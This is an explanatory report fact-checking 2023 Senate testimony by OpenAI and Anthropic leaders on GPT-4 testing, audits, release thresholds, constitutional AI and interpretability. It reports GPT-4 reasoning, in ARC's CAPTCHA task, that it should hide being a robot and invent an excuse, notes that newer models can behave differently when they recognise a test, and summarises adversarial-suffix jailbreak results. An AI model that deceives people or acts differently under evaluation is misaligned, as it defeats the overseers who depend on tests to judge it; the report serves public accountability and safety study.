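An open letter had called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause. Altman replied that OpenAI had already waited more than six months before deploying GPT-4, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start in the next six months. He then argued that the letter framed the issue wrongly and that what mattered was audits, red teaming and safety standards, "not a calendar-clock pause".

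This argument is reasonable, but it weakens the evidence he had just given, since by the same reasoning six months of testing does little to show that GPT-4 was safe. The senators would have learned more from hearing what the tests found and what OpenAI did about the findings.

According to page 19 of the card, which Altman had cited for the six months of testing, OpenAI was worried that releasing GPT-4 would speed up competition between AI developers and lead them to lower their safety standards. It asked forecasters with good track records what would reduce that risk, and their suggestions included a quieter launch and delaying GPT-4 "by a further six months". OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental, and delaying a release is different from pausing training, so the forecast did not oblige the company to wait. But it addressed a question closely related to Hawley's, which was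 whether waiting would help, and Altman did not mention it.

OpenAI still deserves some credit for waiting. No law required it to, and the company published the dates needed to check its claim. Marcus told the senators that competition between search engines had forced Google's parent company, Alphabet, to rush out products. In that market, holding back a finished base model for more than half a year showed unusual restraint. OpenAI later spent much less time testing some of its models.

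The claim of six months is **true but incomplete**. OpenAI did spend six months largely as Altman described. The spoken versions omit that the model was changing throughout, though the prepared statement conveys this. No version mentions that the public first used GPT-4 through Bing, five weeks before its official release.

### From "feedback" to "independent audits"

Altman also described OpenAI's general practice differently in his written and spoken testimony. In his prepared statement, he wrote that before releasing each new version of its models, OpenAI "engages external experts for feedback" and "implements safety and monitoring systems". When he spoke, he said the experts provided "detailed reviews and independent audits" and called the systems "robust".

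People often tidy up a text when they read it aloud, and "detailed reviews" fairly describes some of what the outside experts did. But "independent audits" is a different claim, because an auditor reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on, whereas someone giving feedback tells a company what they noticed and the company decides what to do with it.

The written statement uses the word "audit" only about the security of OpenAI's computers and data. OpenAI audits its security controls, hires outsiders to try to break in, and lets customers read audit reports. These may well be proper audits, but they concern whether someone could steal the model or its users' data, not whether the model behaves safely.

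In his written statement, Altman makes only modest claims about outside checks of the models themselves. He says OpenAI considers it important for independent experts to validate its approach to safety, and gives one example, the Alignment Research Center's "preliminary" test of whether GPT-4 could act on its own. He adds that the company is "exploring additional possibilities" for outside validation and testing. This suggests that OpenAI had started using independent checks but did not have them done before every release.

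### What an independent audit requires

By May 2023 there was no agreement on what an audit of a language model should involve, but researchers had written enough to rule some things out. In *Auditing Large Language Models*, published in February 2023, Jakob Mökander and colleagues described an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an organisation or a system, evaluating it and reporting the result to the people concerned. They proposed auditing at three levels: the developer's procedures, the model before its release, and each product built on the model. For GPT-4, a full set of audits would have covered OpenAI's management of the project, the launch version, and applications such as Bing's chatbot.

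In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues studied auditing in older fields, such as finance and environmental regulation. They found that audits vary widely in who chooses the auditors, what the auditors may see, and what happens after they find a problem, and that these differences affect whether audits work. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI developers accountable.

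Altman gave his own definition of an independent audit at the same hearing. When Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose, Altman's third was to require such audits. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said they would be done by experts from outside both the company and the regulator "who can say the model is or isn't in compliance" with stated safety thresholds. His definition is stricter than Mökander and colleagues' in one way, since it requires a standard that the model can pass or fail.

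The testing of GPT-4 falls short of all these descriptions. The experts came from outside the company, but OpenAI recruited them, chose the areas they worked on and reported their findings. It published no thresholds that GPT-4 had to meet. Altman told Coons that OpenAI used part of the six months for "deciding also what the standards were going to be", so for at least some of that time there was no settled standard to audit against. An auditor's job is to say whether the thing examined is acceptable, but the experts issued no joint verdict on GPT-4. OpenAI states in the system card's acknowledgements that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI".

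In a footnote to the card, OpenAI says it uses "red team" loosely for these exercises and is working towards clearer terms, partly "to avoid false assurances". The term in its claim, "independent audits", implies more assurance than "red team" does.

The Alignment Research Center's test comes closest to an audit, because a separate organisation examined a defined question and reached a conclusion, which OpenAI published. But the test covered only one danger and used versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI did not release.

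Altman's claim of independent audits is overstated. It has some basis, since outsiders examined GPT-4 before its release and OpenAI had its security audited. But Altman said that independent audits happen before the release of "any new system", and the only source he gave for OpenAI's general practice was a blog post by his own company. OpenAI may have commissioned audits that it never published, but then it is odd that he left them out of a written passage about outside validation. The milder account he gave the senators in writing was more accurate, but it does not correct the spoken one, because he did not say in it that audits of the models had yet to take place.

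The difference mattered because a legislator who believes that the leading company already has its models audited will see less need for a law. Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should test AI models and publish scorecards, like the nutrition labels on food. Altman called it a great idea and said he was "excited for a world" in which outside organisations provide such information. The senators therefore heard about independent audits as something OpenAI already does, as something to look forward to, and as something Congress should require. These are compatible, since a company can support making its own voluntary practice compulsory for everyone.

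No senator asked Altman who had audited GPT-4 or whether they could read the report, and neither did Marcus, the most critical witness. Marcus called for independent scientists to evaluate AI systems before and after release, and said he was glad that Altman had mentioned it.

Altman's claim of "robust safety and monitoring systems" is **overstated**. His prepared statement uses "robust" for OpenAI's mix of human and automated checks for misuse, and the company has not published figures on how much misuse those checks catch. In his spoken testimony, he made a smaller addition by applying the word to the safety systems as well. Engineers call a system robust if it keeps working when conditions are difficult or when somebody tries to defeat it. OpenAI has described its safety measures as brittle in some cases, which is close to the opposite.

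## OpenAI's claim that models must pass safety tests before release

A legislator learns little from hearing that a model was tested for months unless some result would have stopped its release. At the May 2023 hearing, Coons said the "fundamental question" was how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to deploy, and then asked about constitutional AI instead. Altman told him that "before we put something out, it needs to meet a bar of safety", but did not say what that bar was.

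According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, one of the rules Altman proposed to Kennedy was a set of safety standards, with "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". Altman gave an example that OpenAI had "used in the past", a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". A model that self-exfiltrates copies itself off its developer's computers without permission. Altman also offered Kennedy's office "a long other list" and promised to send the information.

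Altman was proposing a law to Kennedy, so he did not claim that GPT-4 had passed such tests. But he had already told Coons that there was a bar for release, and he later told Hawley that OpenAI had developed standards and used them in deploying GPT-4. A senator who heard all three answers could easily have assumed that OpenAI had a list of tests with pass marks and that GPT-4 had met them.

### OpenAI's written answer to Kennedy

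In a written follow-up, Kennedy asked for a list of OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations and, in almost exactly Altman's earlier words, for a "specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before deployment.

In reply to the first request, Altman enclosed the GPT-4 system card and directed Kennedy to a "concise list of safety challenges" on page 4. The list has twelve entries, including hallucinations (false statements a model makes up), privacy, cybersecurity and economic impacts. These are subjects OpenAI looked into, and it is hard to see how a model could pass or fail on some of them, such as economic impacts. The following pages describe what OpenAI's testers did and found, but do not give a score that GPT-4 had to reach before release. Altman added that OpenAI and other leading developers were still researching standardized evaluations for dangerous capabilities. He did not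 send the longer list he had mentioned at the hearing, if OpenAI had one.

He gave no list in reply to the second request either. He described OpenAI's process, which he said the company was "constantly refining", and the description differs from the one the senators had heard:

- The amount of testing depends on the model. A completely new one gets extensive testing, and a small change to an existing one gets some of the same tests.
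- A safety board reviews models that are likely to have "significantly greater and more novel capabilities" than those OpenAI has already deployed. Models with comparable technical features do not go to the board, though they "may still receive a range of evaluations".
- OpenAI "will sometimes set specific targets", such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in one category of risk.
- At other times it uses "more holistic and qualitative criteria", such as whether its understanding of the risk has "converged" to a stable point that it believes is sufficiently safe.

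"Converged" seems to mean that further red teaming has stopped changing the company's view of the risks. That is a sensible reason to stop testing, but it shows only that these testers have stopped learning new things, which may happen early if they have similar backgrounds. The company must also decide whether the risks it understands are acceptable, and Altman gave no standard for that decision.

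There are good reasons to use judgement, since a developer can train a model to do well on a fixed list of tests, and a new model may have dangers that the list doesn't cover. But outsiders can't check whether a company's understanding has converged the way they can check whether a model met a published target. Altman also did not tell Kennedy whether OpenAI had set any numerical targets for GPT-4.

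OpenAI sends a model to the safety board when it expects the model to have new abilities, often because it used much more computing power in training. A model of familiar size that was unexpectedly capable could therefore miss the board's review, unless the ordinary tests detected its abilities.

The written answer is still the most candid account of OpenAI's release decisions in the hearing record. Altman told Kennedy that OpenAI used fixed targets only occasionally and otherwise relied on its own judgement, when he could have just sent the system card as the list. His spoken claim about a bar of safety is **true but incomplete**. OpenAI did judge GPT-4's safety before release, but Coons could not tell from the answer that the bar was often a matter of the company's opinion. Altman supplied most of the missing information five weeks later because Kennedy asked for it.

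### The Alignment Research Center's self-replication test

The example Altman gave Kennedy refers to a real test that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran on early versions of GPT-4. OpenAI describes the test in the GPT-4 system card.

GPT-4 only produces text, so ARC first had to give it a way to act. The testers connected it to a program that carried out each command the model wrote and sent back the result, so that it could write the next one.

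Besides the phishing attack and the CAPTCHA puzzle, the model had to install an open-source language model on a new server and make a sensible plan that identified the weak points in its situation. In the CAPTCHA task, ARC prompted it to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It still failed the overall task, so OpenAI judged it "probably not yet capable".

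ARC couldn't fine-tune the model, and it also tested weaker versions than the one OpenAI released. The later improvements included better problem-solving and a longer context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In a loop like ARC's, every command and result adds text, so a short context soon becomes too small to hold the record of what the model has already done.

Altman's statement that OpenAI had used a self-replication test, the one test he offered Kennedy as an example, is **true but incomplete**. OpenAI had tried the test only in a preliminary form, on versions of GPT-4 that it did not release, and a senator considering whether to make such tests compulsory needed to know that. OpenAI also named no result that would have stopped the release.

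Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI had tested for self-exfiltration, because OpenAI listed only some of ARC's tasks. None of the tasks in the system card required GPT-4 to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) off OpenAI's computers. ARC's scenario began with a program that was already on an outside server and reached the model through an account that the company providing the model could close. The closest task was installing an open-source model, but success would have produced a running copy of a different model.

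### Why a failed attempt does not prove a model incapable

A model passes a dangerous-capability test if it doesn't perform the dangerous task. It may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to bring it out. Researchers call this the elicitation problem.

A paper published a year before the hearing had clearly shown that the wording of a prompt can lead testers to badly underestimate a model. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's earlier models a set of arithmetic problems, and it solved 17.7% of them. When they added the words "Let's think step by step", the same model solved 78.7%.

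Long tasks make the problem worse because small improvements at each step compound. Suppose a job has 20 independent steps and the model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes the job in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of attempts. If a better prompt or a little extra training raises its success rate at each step to 98%, it finishes the job in 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of attempts. Real models can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, so these figures are only an illustration of how a model could fail a self-replication test one month and come close to passing it after a modest upgrade.

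People also give models new tools after release. Marcus told the subcommittee that OpenAI had launched plugins for ChatGPT a month after GPT-4, and that other developers had quickly built Auto-GPT, software that could access the internet directly and write source code. He said it frightened him and that an external agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before such a product came out. OpenAI had not made Auto-GPT and could not have included it in its tests. Altman's written answer also does not make clear whether adding tools to a model already in use would require review by the safety board or count as one of the "small tweaks" that need fewer tests.

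If skilled testers with plenty of time, good tools and permission to fine-tune a model cannot make it do something, an ordinary criminal probably can't either. That evidence is strongest when the testers have more resources than anyone likely to misuse the model, a standard ARC's test did not meet.

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, published in late May 2023, discussed these limits. Toby Shevlane wrote it with colleagues who included OpenAI employees and the founder of ARC. Like Altman, they wanted the results of dangerous-capability evaluations to inform release decisions. They also warned that evaluations would miss some dangers, and that trusting them too much could lead developers to deploy risky models. The paper appeared after the hearing, so it cannot count against what Altman said there, but OpenAI had already published the main caveat about ARC's test in March.

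Altman's written answer in June fits the research better than his spoken one. He said he expected "meaningful and effective yardsticks" for dangerous capabilities to develop over time, which implies they did not exist yet.

Later work supported OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-4. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), ARC's evaluation team built four simple agents from language models, including GPT-4, and gave them twelve tasks related to self-replication. The agents completed only the easiest ones. Drawing out a model's full abilities has since become harder in another way, because newer models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

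### The safety board and the trial in India

The safety board that Altman mentioned to Kennedy was probably the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. He did not name the board or say that another company was involved. Microsoft described it a few months later, in response to a request from the British government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and jointly defined capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before it was first released or used in a further product. Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 had gone through this process.

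According to several later accounts, Microsoft tried GPT-4 on users in India before the board had approved it. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that people in India appeared to have encountered the Sydney chatbot months before it became notorious in the United States. But Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature there since late 2020, "based on earlier models", so the earliest reports don't prove that these users had encountered GPT-4.

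Microsoft later confirmed that GPT-4 was involved in the Indian tests, after its spokesman Frank Shaw had told The New York Times that it was not. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reported this in an article on a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker. The admission is strong evidence because it reverses the company's own denial. It also means that some members of the public used an early version of GPT-4 before the Bing preview of February 2023.

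It is less certain what OpenAI's leaders knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, but also that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from less senior staff, or if the leaders did not learn that Microsoft had ignored it. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) describes the test as one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023.

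The directors had a separate complaint about approvals. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) adds, from the New Yorker investigation, that Toner found this out by asking for the documents. Both accounts describe Toner's discovery, so they do not independently confirm each other.

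In May 2024, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She and McCauley argued in an article for The Economist, reported by Fortune (2024), that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. Bret Taylor, by then the chair of OpenAI's board, replied that a law firm's review had found that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety.

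Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. According to the website AI Directory, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a lawyer and senior executive at OpenAI, and sent the model through the board anyway.

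Her testimony deserves more weight than a podcast or an anonymous account because lying would have been a crime, although she now runs a competing company. It concerns a different incident from the one in India, and the safeguard worked in the end. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that OpenAI's general answer to the lawsuit was that Musk was trying to undermine a competitor. A jury rejected his claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit, so the verdict does not show who was right about the safety board.

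In June 2023, nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could check Altman's written statement that a safety board reviews some models. On the evidence available in 2026, the statement is **true but incomplete**. The board existed and reviewed GPT-4, but Microsoft had already given users an early version without the board's approval. It is not clear that Altman knew this when he wrote to Kennedy.

### OpenAI's release thresholds since 2023

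In December 2023, OpenAI came closer to the system Altman had proposed by publishing its first Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling severe risks. The company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several areas of danger. Under the rule in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), it could deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and continue developing only those that scored high or below.

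Before the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI's leaders agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, they would release an earlier version that the team had already tested, a company representative said in an article carried by the Sun Journal. A new Safety Advisory Group received a scorecard of the risks and advised the company's leaders, who made the decision.

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. This version has two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help people with only basic training create a known biological threat. OpenAI can release a model that reaches High only with safeguards that it considers sufficient to minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.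 The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

These thresholds determine when a model needs stronger protection, but reaching one does not by itself bar release. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and released it with extra safeguards. The decision still depends on OpenAI's judgement, as it did in Altman's answer to Kennedy, but the company now applies a written definition that outsiders can read. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

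At the 2023 hearing, Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that models should need a licence if they can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He gave Kennedy self-replication as another example of an ability that should trigger special rules. Of these abilities, only the biological one has a release threshold in the April 2025 framework. OpenAI moved persuasion to other policies and listed self-replication as a subject for further research.

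## Anthropic's 2023 testimony on constitutional AI and interpretability

In May 2023, Coons asked Altman whether training a model on written principles would work better. On 25 July, Amodei of Anthropic, the company that had developed that method, testified to the same subcommittee alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

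Most of Amodei's testimony was a warning. He told senators that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks, and he urged Congress to require safety tests before release. But he also described how Anthropic controls its models, including Claude 2, which it had launched that month. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he named three lines of research: constitutional AI, red teaming and interpretability. The table lists his claims about what these methods do or will do, taken from that statement and the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing.

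| Method | What Amodei said | Where | Present or hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Trains a system to behave according to explicit principles | Statement and opening remarks | Present |
| | Its principles "include attempts to reduce bias", improve accuracy and respect privacy, copyright and child safety | Statement | Present |
| | Makes models "less likely to respond" to potentially harmful biology requests | Statement | Present |
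| | Tells the model not to generate misinformation, though the model may not obey | Answer to Blumenthal | Present |
| | Tells Claude to avoid political bias and discourages it from giving out personal information | Answer to Hawley | Present |
| | Anthropic has "gotten better and better" at making the model follow the principles | Answer to Hawley | Present |
| | "Substantially reduces" the human labour of moderating a model | Answer to Hawley | Present |
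| Red teaming | Tests systems "to uncover bad behavior" | Statement and opening remarks | Present |
| | Is "designed to reduce a wide range" of short-term risks | Statement | Present aim |
| | Is "difficult, but essential" in areas such as biology | Statement | Present |
| | Can seem reliable and later prove not to be | Answer to Blumenthal | Present |
| Interpretability | Tries to understand why AI systems behave as they do | Statement and opening remarks | Present aim |
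| | Is "designed to someday help with long-term risks" | Statement | Hope |
| | Looks inside AI systems to see why they make their decisions | Answer to Klobuchar | Present |
| All three | Claude 2 puts "many of these" into practice, but the measures are "still far from perfect" | Statement and opening remarks | Present |
| Testing in general | Once people can measure the dangers, "it's all going to work out well" | Answer to Hawley | Hope |

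Only two of these statements are hopes. The others are about the present, but most explain what a method is for, and Amodei gave no figures for how well any of the methods worked. That made his claims harder to prove wrong than Altman's 99% figure, but less informative.

Altman's written testimony described "feedback" from experts, but when he spoke he called it "independent audits". Amodei's opening remarks closely followed his written testimony, and his answers added caveats. He told Hawley that he wanted to emphasise "over and over again" that the methods were not yet perfect. His admission that they were "far from perfect" is **supported** by Anthropic's own research.

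### How constitutional AI works

Anthropic had described the method seven months earlier in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which Amodei coauthored. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful, including to people with harmful requests, and trained it in two stages.

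In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers:

1. The researchers give the model a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model explains how.
2. They ask it to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, for example by identifying anything unethical, dangerous or illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without those faults. The new answer calls the idea an invasion of privacy and advises against it.
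4. They repeat the criticism and rewriting until they have four revisions, drawing a principle each time.
5. They train a second model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The researchers used about 183,000 provocative requests. People had written about 42,000 of them, and a model generated the rest.

The second stage works like RLHF, except that a model judges which answers are harmful. The assistant from the first stage writes two answers to each request. Another model reads both, along with a principle, and chooses between them as in a multiple-choice test. The researchers record the probability it gives each answer and rescale the two to add up to one, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. These rescaled probabilities replace human ratings of harm in the rest of the training. People still rated helpfulness, in about 135,000 comparisons.

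Hawley cited a Wall Street Journal article about badly paid Kenyan workers who screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. Amodei replied that constitutional AI reduces the need for such work but does not eliminate it. This claim is **supported** by the evidence above.

The principles affect the model only during training. When a user asks a question, the finished model does not refer to the constitution, and the method includes no separate check of the answer. A senator who heard that the constitution "tells" Claude not to do something might have imagined a rule enforced on every answer. As with RLHF, training gives the model a tendency to follow the principles, but it can still violate them.

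### What Bai and colleagues measured

Crowdworkers compared the assistants by conversing with two models at once and choosing the better reply at each step. Bai and colleagues collected 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, and used them to calculate Elo scores, a rating method borrowed from chess. The workers judged the assistants from the second stage to be less harmful than those trained by RLHF alone. The second-stage assistants also explained their objections, whereas Anthropic's earlier models had often given canned refusals on sensitive subjects.

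Elo scores rank models against each other, so they do not show how often the best one fails. The researchers also used a program trained on crowdworkers' ratings to score harmfulness from 0 to 4 for 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked requests. They cautioned that these scores might be poorly calibrated.

They did not measure whether the model obeyed any particular principle. The wording of the principles may have mattered less than the name "constitution" suggests. Using more principles did not improve the rewritten answers' harmlessness scores, although this was a weak test because many of the 16 were near-duplicates. The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate, yet the rewritten answers were usually less harmful. Some of the benefit may have come from a general push towards caution.

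The results also did not establish how well the model would resist determined misuse. The crowdworkers' conversations resembled the ones used in training, and a skilled attacker would look for approaches that differed from them. The researchers listed robustness as a "remaining issue" and asked whether models could ever become "essentially immune to red-team attacks". They also warned that needing less human feedback could lead developers to release systems that people had not properly observed.

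In a footnote to *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) also wrote that there was "no guarantee" that a model's rankings would be comparable to human feedback. Anthropic's researchers did have some evidence that they could be. On 438 test comparisons, their largest models came close to programs trained on human ratings, provided that the models reasoned step by step first. That result is encouraging, but it is an average over questions that Anthropic wrote, and Russell was right that it doesn't guarantee the rankings will be comparable.

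### The answer about misinformation

Blumenthal asked each witness about immediate threats to the 2024 election. Amodei said that Anthropic trains its model with explicit principles, but added, "It doesn't mean the model will follow the principles". He then said that the company's published constitution tells the model not to generate misinformation.

Amodei's answer is **supported**. Anthropic had published the constitution in May, and one of its principles is to choose the answer with the least deceptive or inaccurate content. In his caveat, he also answered the question a senator most needed to ask, whether writing a principle down makes the model obey it. He did not say how often Claude produced misinformation when asked to, and nobody pressed him for a number.

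Hawley said he was not sure what it meant to tell a model to avoid misinformation, and asked whether Anthropic also told it not to help massive companies make a profit. He was concerned about who chooses the principles. Amodei described the training loop and said that over six months Anthropic had become better at making the model follow its constitution. That claim cannot be checked, because Anthropic had not published a measure of how closely successive versions of Claude followed the constitution.

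In the same exchange, Amodei made a mistake much like Altman's about GPT-4's training date. He told Hawley, "We don't train on, you know, publicly available information." The sentence as printed is **contradicted** by Anthropic's model card for Claude, published two weeks earlier, which lists publicly available information from the internet among the training data. Amodei was talking about privacy and probably meant personal data. Hawley did not question the statement. He later described how much personal information is on the web and asked whether AI companies should pay to use it. Bengio answered, and Amodei did not return to his remark.

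### Red teaming and biological weapons

Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei reported that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He then wrote that Anthropic had taken measures to "ensure" that people did not misuse its current system for this purpose.

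Amodei's word "ensure" was too strong. In the next sentence he wrote, more accurately, that constitutional AI had made the models "less likely" to respond to harmful requests. Anthropic had also built systems to identify and stop users who broke its rules. In his spoken testimony, he said only that the company had "instituted mitigations". Outsiders could not check how much less likely a harmful answer had become. Amodei offered senators a private briefing, and there are good reasons to keep the details of such a study secret, but a refusal rate would have revealed little sensitive information.

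Russell gave senators some reason to doubt Amodei's claim. He quoted a June 2023 paper about an experiment with students at MIT, who within an hour had gotten advice from chatbots on causing a pandemic. The paper called training that relies heavily on RLHF "inadequate" to prevent this. It did not assess constitutional AI, so the result is only indirect evidence about Amodei's claim.

Amodei was more careful about red teaming. Blumenthal said that Anthropic had used experts, while he believed another company had used graduate students, and asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed great expertise, but warned that developers can think a test is reliable and "find out later that that really wasn't the case". He had already told Blumenthal that some systems would probably pass their tests and then turn out to be unsafe, so regulators would need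 a way to recall them. These statements are **supported** by the weaknesses in OpenAI's testing of GPT-4.

Amodei told Hawley that things would "work out well" once people could measure the dangers, which was more hopeful than the rest of his testimony. After measuring a danger, a developer must still find a way to remove it or decide not to release the model.

### Attacks on Claude in July 2023

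Public evidence already showed by the day of the hearing that constitutional AI had not made Claude immune to jailbreaks. *Jailbroken*, the study that defeated GPT-4's refusals, had come out earlier in July and also tested an older version of Claude. It found at least one attack that worked for every request in its curated set. Like Altman in May, Amodei did not mention jailbreaks, although Amodei's caveats covered the general point.

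Stronger evidence came two days after the hearing, when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) released *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They had automated the search for jailbreaks. Their program looked for a string that, when added to the end of a forbidden request, would make a model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search requires access to a model's internal numbers, so they ran it on smaller models that anyone can download. They then tried the resulting strings on commercial models, whose internals they could not see.

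The table shows how many of 388 harmful requests each model made a reasonable attempt to carry out. An attack counted as successful if any of several strings worked.

| Model | Developer | Plain request | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant version) | Anthropic | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0.0% | 2.1% |
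| PaLM 2 | Google | 0.0% | 66.0% |

In their text, Zou and colleagues give somewhat higher figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%. PaLM 2's result is not quite comparable, because they let it answer each request eight times and counted the attack as a success if any answer complied. Even without an attack, GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests. Altman's claim in May implied a rate below 1%, though for a different list of requests.

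Claude 2 did far better than the others, complying with about eight of 388 requests. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, but the researchers gave several reasons for caution. They had tuned their attack strings on models that learned from ChatGPT's answers, which probably made the attack work best on OpenAI's models. Claude's chat website also seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model, which may partly explain the low figure. And when one researcher began with an innocent-looking exchange, the attack succeeded on a request Claude 2 had previously refused. Constitutional AI alone cannot explain Claude 2's result, because Anthropic used the method for its Claude models in general and the older Claude complied with 47.9% of requests.

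These results came after Amodei's testimony and do not count against him. The researchers had shared preliminary findings with Anthropic before publication, but they do not say when, and nothing indicates that he had seen them. The results fit what he told the subcommittee, since a model that refused every plain request could still fail when someone added a strange string of text.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, warned the senators that developers had "no way to guarantee" that AI systems would behave as intended. He compared setting a goal for an AI to writing a contract, which cannot cover every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording but defeat its purpose. A constitution for a model has the same weakness. The July attacks exposed another weakness, because the models had learned to refuse the attackers' requests but complied when the wording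 around those requests changed.

### What interpretability could do in 2023

Listeners could most easily have been misled about interpretability. In his opening remarks, Amodei listed it with two methods that Anthropic was already using on Claude, then said that Claude 2 put many of these improvements into practice, without saying which. Later he told Klobuchar that some of Anthropic's research involved looking inside AI systems to see "why they make the decisions that they make".

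In July 2023, researchers could explain a few simple behaviours, mostly in small models. Amodei's written statement links to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 Anthropic paper about how models continue a pattern. If a rare surname has already appeared in a text and its first syllable comes up again, certain components find the earlier occurrence and predict the rest. Removing these components from small, simplified models weakened the ability, but the evidence for larger models was mostly correlational. *Interpretability in the Wild*, published the same year by Kevin Wang and colleagues, traced how a small version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, identifies which of two named people is being given something. The explanation involved 26 components and covered one kind of sentence.

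In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried to speed this up. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, they used GPT-4 to study the neurons of one of the larger GPT-2 models. A neuron is a unit in the network that becomes more or less active depending on the text. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity and proposed an explanation, for instance that the neuron responds to comparisons. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. The researchers scored each explanation by how closely the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

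Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Most explanations scored poorly, including those that people wrote. This version of GPT-2 was also tiny by 2023 standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the 175 billion that Russell gave for ChatGPT.

Even a perfect explanation of this kind would describe only the text that activates a neuron, not how the model uses that activation. A dangerous behaviour would also probably involve many neurons at once. Nobody could have relied on these methods to detect dangerous behaviour in a model like Claude 2.

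Russell said much the same at the hearing, telling the senators that the "internal principles of operation" of large language models "remain a mystery". In his written statement he added that this ignorance was "not for want of trying", since hundreds of papers had described attempts to look inside. He also thought the models might be forming their own objectives, and that no one could find out what they were. This was a fair description of commercial models, though researchers understood more about small ones.

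A senator who heard only Amodei's opening remarks and his answer to Klobuchar could have left believing that Anthropic already knew why Claude made its decisions. The senator would have had less reason to think the company could detect dangerous behaviour by examining the model's internals. Amodei said in his opening remarks that it was "not currently easy to detect all the bad behaviors" of a system before releasing it widely. He later told Hawley that without testing "we're blind", which would not be true if researchers could find those behaviours by looking inside the model.

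His written claim that interpretability was "designed to someday help" is **supported**. His answer to Klobuchar is **true but incomplete**, because he did not say how little the research could explain. He may have meant to, since he had begun another sentence when her time ran out. Blumenthal promised to "circle back to the black box algorithms", but no senator did, and no written questions from the hearing were published. Interpretability had advanced a lot by the time Anthropic testified again in 2025.

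### Training on principles in 2026

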